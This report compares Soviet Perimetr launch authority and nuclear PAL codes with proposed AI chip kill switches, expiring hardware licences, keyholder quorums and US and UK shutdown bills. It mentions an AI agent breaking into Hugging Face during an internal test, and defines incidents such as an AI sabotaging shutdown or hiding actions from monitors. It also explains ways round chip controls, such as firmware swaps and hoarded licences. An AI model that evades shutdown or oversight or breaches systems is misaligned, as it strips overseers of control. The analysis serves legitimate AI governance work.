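Blair wrote that the United States gave its commanders advance authority to order retaliation in much the same circumstances that would trigger the Soviet system, namely lost contact with the national leadership and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He traced these arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s and presumed that they were still in force in 1993. He called them America's own version of the doomsday machine, with fewer gadgets and more people entitled to order a launch.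 Both countries gave conditional authority to people lower in the chain of command, but the Soviet arrangement concentrated it in a few command posts and built some of the conditions into equipment.

### Soviet locks and codes

The Soviet Union needed its missiles to launch if a strike killed its leaders, but not before, so it also needed locks. According to public accounts, it had them, but the accounts differ on who held the codes.

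Blair writes that the general staff held back part of the "unlock" codes so that lower commands could not launch by themselves. The message that activated the radio station supplied the missing part. On this account, a disobedient crew in the bunker would have been physically unable to launch anything before activation. Podvig gives a similar but less definite account in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, writing that the preliminary command made a launch physically possible, "presumably by removing some safety locks".

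The Russian version of The Insider's article describes reserve command posts that can use their own authorization codes. They may do so once the system has confirmed that contact with the supreme commander is lost and has detected nuclear explosions, provided that the commander approved this kind of retaliation beforehand. The article does not specify whether the posts hold complete codes all the time, in which case a crew could break the rule requiring the commander's approval, or whether the codes work only after another lock has opened, which would be compatible with Blair's account.

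It is just as unclear who at the top must authorise a launch. Ryabikhin writes that three people have the portable terminals that send codes permitting nuclear use: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. Blair maintained that the armed forces in both Russia and the United States held every code needed for an all-out attack, so a president's codes were not physically necessary. Podvig told a reader of his website that the designers had made sure that even the Soviet General Secretary could not bypass the preliminary command and did not have sole authority. An American president, by contrast, can order a launch without anyone's agreement.

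None of these accounts explains how the locks work, how many wrong attempts they allow or how long the codes are. It isn't clear whether the locks are in the warheads, as with most American PALs, or in the equipment that launches the missiles. Blair's description suggests they are in the launch equipment, since he says the codes prevented unauthorized launches.

### What is known about its present state

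The clearest official statement came in 2011, when General Sergei Karakayev, commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimetr existed and was on combat duty. Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei* quotes him as saying that Perimetr's rockets could deliver the order for a retaliatory strike if there was no other way to reach some of the launchers. This matches Podvig's description of Perimetr as a backup communications link.

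In 2018 Viktor Yesin, who had commanded the same forces in the 1990s, told the newspaper *Zvezda* that Perimetr was working and "has even been improved". According to Peck's report of the interview, Yesin did not explain the improvement. Yesin added that by the time the system operated, Russia could launch only the missiles that had survived the first attack. He was retired, so his remarks are informed opinion, not an official announcement.

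The 2025 remark is less useful as evidence. On 31 July, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chair of Russia's Security Council, warned Donald Trump to remember how dangerous the "fabled" Dead Hand could be. Trump responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to move, according to il Giornale's *Putin rispolvera la “Mano Morta”*. Medvedev was making a threat in a public quarrel and gave no information about the system. LADbible's *Russia has 'Doomsday' nuclear war response that will obliterate anything it targets* treated the remark as Russia's first public mention of Perimetr since 1985, but Karakayev's interview alone disproves that claim.

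Other stories about Perimetr are just as poorly supported. Ryabikhin repeats a report that artificial intelligence software runs the central part of the system, but says it is unconfirmed. Readers of Podvig's website asked him whether the Dead Hand was a giant cobalt bomb like the one in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, and he replied that no such device existed.

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that Russia had reactivated the system. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), a joint investigation with the *Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, used more than two million procurement documents to trace a large expansion of Object 1335 between 2018 and 2024. The Insider reports about 20,000 tonnes of steel and at least 24 underground chambers. According to Digi24's *Obiectul 1335 de sub Muntele Apocalipsei*, Jeffrey Lewis,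 a nuclear weapons specialist at Stanford, told the investigators that the simplest explanation was that Russia was probably putting the Dead Hand back into operation. Tom Røseth of the Norwegian Command and Staff College thought the work was mainly meant to protect the bunker from new American weapons that can penetrate deep underground.

Podvig accepts that the construction took place but rejects the word "reactivated", because Russia never switched the system off. He notes that the Dossier Center's own story does not describe the work as a reactivation. The unit history he translated, from a poster the Dossier Center found, supports him on the bunker, and the statements of 2011 and 2018 support him on Perimetr itself. Records of an army buying steel and cable can't show that a system was dormant beforehand.

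The more important claim in the 2026 reports comes from Major-General Viktor Khalin, a retired officer who took part in the upgrade after 2005. He writes that the system inside the bunker can now work in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In an automated mode machines do much of the work but a person completes the sequence, whereas an automatic mode needs no further human action after activation. The Insider also cites a Colonel Andreyev, who wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023 after years of trial operation.

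Khalin worked on the project, which makes his claim more credible than press stories, but it is still the word of one retired officer. An automatic mode could also exist without anyone using it. Podvig believes the mode is decades old and sees no sign that the upgrade changed the basic principles of Russian command. He thinks people would still have to issue the preliminary command before either mode could lead to a launch.

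## Kill signals and expiring licences for AI chips

A kill signal for AI chips works only if the sender knows which hardware to stop and has a working channel to it, and if whatever receives the signal acts on it. The stop order in the early Perimetr design had a similar weakness, because it might never have got through.

Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that shutting down one building or data centre could be "trivially easy", because someone can pull a plug or cut the internet connection. AI gets harder to find as it runs in more places. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point points out in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI also runs on phones, laptops and company networks, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

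The target of a shutdown can also be unclear. An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, a short program that calls the model and carries out its instructions. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor, told USA Today that a harness cut off from one company's model can switch to another's, and concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to work. Halting chips partly avoids this problem, since a halted chip can't run anyone's model, but the harness could still use a model on any working chip.

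A kill signal can fail even if it reaches the right place. Backup power can keep chips running after the grid supply is cut, and an operator may refuse an order to shut down. If a chip's off command is only ordinary software, a thief can install different software that ignores it.

### From one chip to a whole data centre

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe several levels at which someone can stop an AI system, from the chips and buildings up to the networks and software. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people or companies with technical control of the switch. The intervention owner doesn't have to be the company that developed or owns the system. A cloud company, for example, can cut off a customer running another firm's model.

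A stop can also be narrow or broad within a level. An operator can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre at the physical infrastructure level, and block one internet address or a large group of them at the network level. A narrow stop does less collateral damage but may miss part of the problem. In CSET's example of a simple case, a criminal is misusing a commercial model, and the provider can block them by closing an account or filtering an address. An agent that has escaped from a test environment without its developer noticing is much harder to stop, because that may take several broad shutdowns by different owners.

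Whoever orders a shutdown first has to find out where the incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them. Afterwards, someone has to check that the shutdown worked. None of this is built into the switch, and in an emergency it could take longer than the shutdown.

Most of the American bills with "kill switch" in their names would apply to companies. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most expensive commercial systems to keep the ability to shut them down, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The AI Emergency Button Act would leave that decision to the companies,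 and the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track it in September 2026, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). These bills rely on a known company that will obey the law, so they would do little about chips that a smuggler has hidden.

### One licence, step by step

The embedded off-switch that Petrie proposed in 2025 is meant for that harder case. A manufacturer would scatter thousands of small circuits called security blocks across each AI chip. Each block would control some operation that the chip needs in order to work, and each would check its own licences. One block would go through the following cycle:

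1. The chip powers on with the block's allowance at zero, so the operation that the block controls is unavailable.
2. The block generates a random number, known as a nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to the authorizer.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs the nonce with a secret private key. The signed reply is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. It also checks that the licence is for the nonce it sent out. If both checks succeed, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
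5. The block subtracts one from the allowance for every operation it lets through.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls until a new licence arrives.

The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each renewed their licences twice a day for five years, they would use about 36 trillion nonces. Petrie calculates that the chance of a new 128-bit nonce matching one of those would be about one in 10 trillion trillion.

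The public key can check a signature but can't produce one, so the chip holds no secret that would let a thief make licences. PAL codes are too short for this kind of cryptography, but a chip licence can be much longer because computers deliver it, so nobody has to read it out over a radio or type it into a bomb.

A block can control very simple logic. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that sends a packet of data left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. If the switches stop, data no longer reaches the right parts of the chip and the results are useless. A PAL also stops a step that every use requires, but the chip design does this in thousands of places, so defeating one block gains an attacker very little.

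This design avoids having to send an off signal to a hidden or disconnected chip, because whoever wants to use the chip has to make contact. But the blocks still have to halt when they should, so the design depends on how well they resist tampering.

### What the blocks would cost

Most of a block's area would be used to check signatures. Petrie cites a compact circuit for this with about 9,000 logic gates. He assumes four transistors per gate and rounds the total up to 40,000. The random-number generator can take as few as 70 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, which is 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

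Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget. He expects each block to need extra circuitry to stop attackers from reading secrets through its power use or disrupting its checks with sudden changes in voltage. Petrie's main design keeps no secret in the block, so the first attack matters less, but the second still applies. Even if each block were ten times as large, 10,000 of them would take up only 5 per cent of the chip. The commercial cost would be noticeable but not absurd, and the manufacturer could reduce it by using fewer blocks.

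Petrie accepts that, besides using transistors, thousands of extra circuits could complicate the chip's layout, and that a flaw in them could block legitimate use. The chip also has to send out its nonces, which he estimates at about 10 kilobytes of data. That figure fits a chip with closer to 1,000 blocks, since 10,000 nonces of 128 bits come to 160 kilobytes. Either amount is trivial for an ordinary internet connection, but Petrie warns that operators who keep their data centres off outside networks may worry about secrets leaking out with the nonces. Such operators may object to sending any data at all.

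If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each needed one licence per block every day, the authorizer would have to produce about 116,000 signatures a second. Computers can do that, but people can't examine each request, so in practice people would decide which chips to approve and software would sign the licences.

### Operations, not hours

Petrie's design measures the allowance in operations, so a licence doesn't run out on a fixed date. Suppose the allowance covers seven days of operations at full load. A chip working at half that rate would run for two weeks, and one that sat almost idle could keep most of its allowance for months, as long as it stayed on, because losing power resets the allowance to zero.

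An authorizer that stops signing therefore knows the most work a chip can still do, but not when the chip will stop. This suits preventing a large training run, which takes an enormous number of operations. It works less well for stopping an agent that is already attacking a computer network, since the agent may do its damage with a small part of the remaining allowance. A kill signal is faster there, if it can reach the chip.

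A PAL has no allowance that runs down, so once someone enters the correct code, the weapon stays unlocked until someone locks it again. That is why the separate coded switch in the B-1 bomber mattered so much. A state that has given out a PAL code can't withdraw its permission just by sending no further messages, as the authorizer of a licensed chip can.

### The firmware version

Petrie's blocks need new chips, but a cruder form of licensing might work on some chips that companies already own. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version of "offline licensing" that a manufacturer could deliver by updating a chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it. RAND researchers and others had proposed the general idea earlier.

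In this version the licence is a small signed file that names one chip and allows it a set number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace its work. When the chip starts, or when its last licence runs out, the firmware looks for a licence in memory. It checks the signature, the chip's identity and whether the licence number is higher than any it has already used. If the file passes, the firmware records the number and lets the chip run until the cycles are used up. Otherwise the chip does no computation.

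Petrie's example licence allows a million billion clock cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days. Cycles track running time more closely than operations do, because the clock usually keeps ticking while the chip waits for work. Petrie chose cycles partly for this reason, since rules about running time are easier to write.

An owner can load several of these licences in advance, which helps if a connection fails. But the owner can also save them up and keep using the chip after the authorizer has stopped issuing new ones. Petrie suggests that before issuing more licences, regulators could ask for a signed report from the chip showing that it had used its old ones. Hoarding licences is harder with embedded blocks, because each licence has to match a nonce that the block generated.

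The firmware version would be little more than a nuisance to an attacker unless the chip rejects firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, rejects old firmware that lacks the licence check, and records used licences in memory that an owner can't easily alter. Nvidia's public description of the H100 implies that it has all three features, but doesn't give the amount of free protected memory. Petrie guesses that there may be only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If a chip had 100 and used one for each licence, every licence would have to last about 18 days to cover five years of continuous use. A shortage of memory could therefore force the authorizer to issue longer licences than it wanted.

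He estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, and that in the best case it could be deployed within a year. Nvidia had restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips in 2021, which was probably more complicated because it had to distinguish mining from other work.

Updating chips already in use would be harder than these estimates suggest, because an update has much the same problem as a kill signal. Someone has to know where the chip is, get the new firmware to it and have the owner install it. Petrie suggests getting owners to update through legal requirements, warranty conditions and easier approval for future purchases. These might persuade a large American cloud company, but a smuggler would have good reason to keep the old firmware. Firmware-based licensing would therefore be most useful on new chips, which could leave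 the factory with the licence check installed and older firmware blocked.

### A separate guarantee processor

A more ambitious design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), would put the controls in a second processor. Petrie and three co-authors proposed it, and Ansari describes how it would work. The "guarantee processor" would share a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip and monitor all instructions and data going in or out. It could require an operating licence, as the other two designs do, but it could also enforce more detailed rules. For instance, it could count the computation used to train a model and produce a record for an inspector, including evidence that the chip had not done forbidden kinds of work.

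This would let a government do more than choose between on and off. A developer might have permission to run existing models but not to train a new one above a certain size, while the embedded blocks, in their basic form, can only let the chip run or stop it. (Petrie mentions licences for particular workloads as something to add later.)

Putting all the checks in one place has drawbacks, however. An attacker who gets past the guarantee processor defeats the whole system, rather than just one of thousands of embedded blocks. The guarantee processor could also slow the chip down, because all data has to pass through it, and Ansari found no published work on by how much. The designers said they were confident that some variant was feasible, but accepted that early versions might have weaker security and simpler rules.

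| Design | Where the check happens | What it counts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | In the chip's built-in software | Clock cycles | An update, plus security features that some existing chips seem to have |
| Embedded security blocks | In thousands of circuits across the chip | Operations through each block | A new chip design |
| FlexHEG | In one processor beside the AI chip | Computation, with records of data and instructions | A new processor and a tamper-resistant enclosure |

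A chip doesn't have to stop completely when its licence expires. According to Ansari, RAND's version of offline licensing would cut it to 1 per cent of its normal performance. That would make large-scale training impractical but leave the owner enough capacity to shut work down in an orderly way or fix a problem with the licence. RAND compared it with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that lets customers pay to unlock features already built into their processors. Hardware that checks for permission therefore already exists, though a state or a smuggling ring would be a much more serious threat to it than Intel's paying customers.

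### What is ready now

Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI hardware as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". He rated embedded off-switches and FlexHEG as "requires R&D", meaning that they are plausible but have no working prototype. Licensing that builds on the security features of existing commercial chips is "near-term", but a version that could resist a state with physical possession of the chip also "requires R&D". The ratings rely on published work, so a chipmaker could have made more progress in private.

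By contrast, cloud companies already routinely suspend customers and limit their access to chips. Ansari rates both this and physical inspection of data centres as currently deployable. Neither method works on a chip whose location and operator are unknown.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that these would take another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Governments can require them only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, so he worries that manufacturing could spread to other countries before the technology is ready.

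The four years for deployment are needed because Petrie's blocks can't be added to a finished chip. He cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, and every new chip had the blocks, chips without them would provide less than 4 per cent of the total computing power after four years, even if none wore out. That share would include every working chip made before the change, and those chips could still do everything they do today. Whether that matters depends on how much computation a dangerous model needs by then.

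### The Chip Security Act

The American bill most likely to put new controls on AI chips would track them, not switch them off. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist, planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. He then co-sponsored the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 May 2025. It focuses on confirming that exported chips are where they should be.

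Nvidia had campaigned against "backdoors" and "kill switches" in its products. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page by supporters of the bill, replies that the text "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would disable a chip outside a permitted area). On this wording, a manufacturer could still choose to install a kill switch.

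Critics were also concerned that the bill could disclaim any requirement for a kill switch and still order a study of one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* pointed out that the bill would have the Commerce Department study whether chips needed further mechanisms, including ones that reduced their performance or shut them down.

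A House committee later approved a substitute version of the text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. FDD Action (2026), which urged members to vote for the bill, said this version included a rule of construction to ensure that the required mechanisms would not affect how advanced chips function, and an assessment of possible improvements to those mechanisms.

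By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Her sources described the late changes to the chip measures as minimal.

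The tracking itself seems feasible. The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account, but at the end of November it announced that newer cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Amerykanie uszczelniają blokadę Chin. Nvidia będzie sprawdzać, gdzie są jej chipy*.

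A kill signal first needs a known target, and tracking would help provide one. One method times a signal's journey to and from the chip, and CAIS Action Fund puts its accuracy at about 50 miles. That is enough to show that a chip has left Singapore for mainland China, but not which building it is in. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes that the act would not give anyone the means to disable a chip found in the wrong place. Foster plans to propose that in a separate bill in 2027, which would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and have the chip verify the licence before connecting.

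## Who holds the codes

A law that made chips depend on licences, as Foster proposes, would have to name someone to sign the licences. Nuclear states face a similar choice over who holds the codes to their weapons, and every arrangement they have tried has a weakness. A code is easier for a thief or a frightened officer to get if many people hold it, but if only a few do, an attack that kills them or cuts their communications can leave the weapons locked.

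Without a lock, whoever is standing next to a weapon may be able to use it. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, writes that one of France's nuclear tests in French Algeria was really a way to destroy a bomb before rebel generals could get hold of it. A coded lock lets a government keep control from a distance, but a thief can copy the code, which is harder to notice than a missing bomb.

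### Splitting a code and delegating authority

Split knowledge means that no single person knows a whole code. For example, two people each knew half the combination to a mechanical lock. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a weapon or perform a critical step alone, and each person must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule still helps if both people know the entire code, but only while they are watching each other. Split knowledge works even when nobody is watching, unless one person learns the other's half.

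Cutting a short code in half is also a poor way to split it. Someone who knows two of the four digits has only 100 combinations left to try. Trying them all at one attempt every ten seconds takes less than 17 minutes, unless the lock limits wrong tries.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that avoids this problem. To split a secret number between two people, someone draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each person a different point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the secret, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. With both points, the two people can draw the line and read off the secret. Using a parabola instead of a line makes three people necessary. Real systems use whole-number arithmetic instead of drawings. The method also allows spare points, so that any three of five people can recover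 the secret even if the other two lose theirs.

Spare shares are one safeguard against an attack on the keyholders. Another is advance delegation, in which subordinates receive conditional authority before an attack, as they did under Perimetr. They cannot use that authority if the weapons are locked and they have no code. But if they hold the code from the start, only discipline stops them from acting before the conditions are met. According to Blair, the Soviet general staff avoided both problems by sending the authority and the missing part of the unlock codes together.

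According to Ryabikhin, Russia's ordinary command system requires any two of three officials to issue an order. One official's death therefore wouldn't block an order, but two deaths would.

### The eight zeros

A code gives little protection if everyone near the lock knows it. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman missile launch officer in the 1970s, later claimed that the unlocking code at the launch sites had been 00000000 for years. The US Air Force denied it.

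An eight-digit code has 100 million possible values, and a person trying one every ten seconds would need more than 30 years to get through them all. If Blair is right, the code gave no protection against the launch crews, the insiders the lock was supposed to restrain. Other safeguards, such as the need for two officers to act together, would still have applied.

Bellovin thinks Blair mislabelled the Minuteman launch lock as a PAL. A PAL is part of the weapon and sits inside its tamper-resistant barrier, while the Minuteman lock controlled the launch vehicle. If a thief removed the warhead from a missile, the launch lock would stay behind. The thief would still have to defeat the warhead's own safety mechanisms, including sensors that detect the acceleration and free fall of a missile flight. Bellovin suspects that a thief could fake those signals because they come from outside the barrier.

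This correction doesn't settle whether the code was all zeros. Blair was describing equipment he had worked with, so his claim deserves some weight, and the denial comes from the institution he was accusing. Bellovin was "not particularly surprised" by the claim, since the Pentagon worried a great deal about malfunctions that might prevent a launch. But he had no inside knowledge, so his view shows only that the story is plausible. The zeros are poor evidence about PALs either way, but if Blair is right, they are better evidence that an organisation which fears being locked out may keep a lock without keeping its code secret.

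The location of the lock matters for AI chips too. A licence check built into a chip stays with it if the chip is stolen. A cloud company that controls its chips only by suspending customers' accounts can't cut off a thief, just as the Minuteman lock would be left behind if someone stole the warhead.

### Does a PAL require several people?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) cites PALs as a precedent for requiring several parties to agree before a risky AI training run can go ahead. PALs are a good precedent for hardware that won't work without permission from someone far away, but a weaker one for requiring several people to give that permission.

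A PAL checks only the code, so a lock that two officers open by entering half each will also open for one officer who has learned both halves. A PAL that required two different codes, as the Nuclear Weapon Archive describes, would also open for one person who had both. The need for two people comes from the way the armed forces split the code and guard the weapon.

An AI chip could enforce more of the arrangement itself. A manufacturer could wire in five public keys, one for each keyholder, and design the chip to accept a licence only if it carried valid signatures from three of them. The chip would reject a licence with only two signatures, however senior the signatories were. But it would verify only the signatures, not who made them, so a person who stole three private keys could sign a valid licence alone.

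Checking several signatures would take longer or need more circuitry, and signature checks already account for most of the area of Petrie's security blocks. Threshold signatures would avoid the extra checks. Each keyholder has a share of one private key, and enough of them together can produce a single ordinary signature without ever assembling the key. The chip needs only one public key and one check. With Shamir's method alone, somebody would have to reassemble the private key before signing, and an attacker would then need to compromise only the computer they used.

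### Five keyholders

The quorum is the number of keyholders, out of a larger group, who must agree before an authorization is valid. Suppose the group has five keyholders. Each has a 0.1 chance of being unavailable when someone needs a signature, and a 0.01 chance of being compromised, meaning an attacker can sign with that person's key. Assume for now that what happens to one keyholder has no effect on the others.

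When three of five keyholders must approve, authorization fails if at least three are unavailable. If each keyholder independently has a 0.1 chance of being unavailable, the chance that exactly three are is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.0081, because there are ten ways to choose three people out of five. Adding the chances that four or five are unavailable gives about 0.0086. An attacker can forge an authorization if at least three keyholders are compromised. If each independently has a 0.01 chance of being compromised, the chance of this is about 0.00001.

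| Quorum | Chance that authorization fails | Chance that an attacker can forge it |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 0.00001 | 0.049 |
| Two of five | 0.00046 | 0.00098 |
| Three of five | 0.0086 | 0.00001 |
| Four of five | 0.081 | 0.00000005 |
| Five of five | 0.41 | 0.0000000001 |

Requiring more keyholders to agree makes a command harder to forge but more likely to fail. If each keyholder is independently unavailable 10 per cent of the time and compromised 1 per cent of the time, a system that needs three of five is about 12 times less likely to fail than one that relies on a single person, and about 1,000 times harder to forge. Adding checks to a single chain of command can't improve both, because it doesn't add spare keyholders as a quorum does.

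Much of this benefit disappears if one event can affect every keyholder. If there is a 0.01 chance that a flaw in the signing software exposes all five keys at once, the chance of forgery is at least 0.01 for every quorum in the table. For three of five, that is about 1,000 times the original figure. Five officials who answer to one minister have a similar problem, since a single instruction might produce five signatures. A government could make the keyholders more independent by choosing people from different institutions and having them use different equipment in different places. A war or a large power cut could still make several of them unavailable together.

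### The power to refuse

With an expiring licence, keyholders can stop the chips by doing nothing. If *k* out of *n* keyholders must sign each renewal, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop the chips by refusing to sign, because only *k* − 1 are left.

Shutting everything down takes three refusals if three of the five keyholders must sign, but only one if all five must. A government might choose five of five because it sounds like the most widely shared form of authority, and so let any one keyholder shut everything down. An attacker who had compromised one keyholder could also do this by withholding that person's signature, and the chance that at least one of the five is compromised is 4.9%.

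For *n* keyholders, the number needed to keep the chips running and the number needed to stop them always add up to *n* + 1. If stopping the chips takes four of five keyholders, any two can keep them running over the objections of the other three. Making it harder for a small group to stop the chips therefore makes it easier for a small group to keep them running. With five keyholders, the even split is to require three for each.

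Failure to get signatures from three of five keyholders causes a missed stop if they must sign a kill signal, but a false stop if they must renew a licence. The chance of failure is 0.0086 in both cases. With one-day licences and one attempt at each renewal, that comes to about three false stops a year. Longer licences would leave time for more attempts, which would help more if the missing keyholders are asleep than if they are in hospital.

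Because software would sign the licences for Petrie's chips, the keyholders might just approve a list of chips and let renewals continue until a quorum ordered a stop. The scheme would then work like a kill signal sent to the licensing server, which is far easier to reach than a hidden chip. But anyone who took control of the server could start or stop renewals alone, unless signing also needed a quorum.

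### The order of 12 June 2026

The United States has already forced an AI company to withdraw models without special hardware. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises a Lawfare article by Alan Rozenshtein, calls the order the first use of export controls against a live AI model.

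Export rules gave the department a plausible basis for the order, but it is unsettled whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The government claimed that a trusted partner had shown how to get around a model's safeguards and produce a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow, already known to regulators and also present in competing models. According to Small Wars Journal, no independent technical standard or process existed for deciding who was right.

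One department could therefore act without anyone else's agreement. A demand about foreigners also cut off Americans, because the company had no narrower switch that would satisfy it. Rozenshtein called it ironic that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued days earlier that the government should have such a power, with safeguards against arbitrary use.

### Who would decide under the new bills

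Congress has yet to decide who should be able to order a shutdown, what the order could cover and what would justify it. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, call these questions "dangerously unclear".

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to the secretary of homeland security. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had taken place. Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down or hiding its actions from the people monitoring it. Unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of economic damage would also count. A system's pursuit of a goal that its developer never intended would count too, and that category could be very broad.

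The order would have to be proportionate. The secretary could begin by telling a company to limit access, cut the system's computing power or disable one capability, and could later order a full shutdown. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. On that description, neither would have to agree, so the secretary could still make the decision alone.

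The company would carry out the shutdown order itself, and Homeland Security would have no switch of its own. The company would also keep the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its operating records, and confirm what it had done. Officials could then check through audits or inspections. The bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the system, or about $1.4 million a day. For a company near that threshold, the fine of up to $20 million a day could be many times what it gained by leaving the system on, but the fine would deter a company earning tens of billions a year less.

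Many organisations that use AI would struggle to carry out such an order themselves. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79 per cent had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. The bill puts the duty only on developers whose systems cost more than $100 million in computing to train.

The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. In July 2026, an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal OpenAI test. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only incidents outside "structured testing" and systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test and used an unreleased OpenAI model. As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted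 it passed before the new Congress began in January, when he would join the House Democratic leadership.

Competing bills, including the AI Emergency Button Act, would give the government less direct power. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents. The FRONTIER Act deals with oversight of advanced AI, and its original text would stop states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those categories don't obviously include a kill switch, but they show that Congress may also have to decide how much states can do. Lieu says he would reject a bill that barred states from going beyond federal standards.

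On 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered an expert panel to draft an AI safety guide and to consider a kill switch among its options, according to The Indian Express (2026). About two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that would have required companies to have one. The new order is a change of direction, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to use a kill switch.

### Britain's refusal

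Unlike the American bills, British proposals would have covered data centres directly. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, supported by 11 MPs. It would have let a government minister turn off data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises. They would have received as much notice as possible so they could challenge a decision in the High Court. The court would have provided an independent check, but a challenge takes time, and the power was meant for emergencies.

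In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a similar last-resort power in the House of Lords. The government rejected it on the 11th, as LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports. A spokesperson argued that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere.

This is a good reason to doubt that Britain could shut down a model running abroad. It is less convincing for a model in a British data centre, the case Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI had in mind. He argued that a country that can't shut down a threat on its own soil isn't fully sovereign over AI. A shutdown power that works only in British data centres can still be worth having if the government understands that limit.

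TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, written by an executive, treats the proposal as dead and favours having organisations revoke an agent's access to particular systems. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails on which he wants international agreement. One is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Stepping in could mean a shutdown or something much milder, and the guardrail doesn't specify who would do it.

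### Can sharing authority answer the fear of concentrated power?

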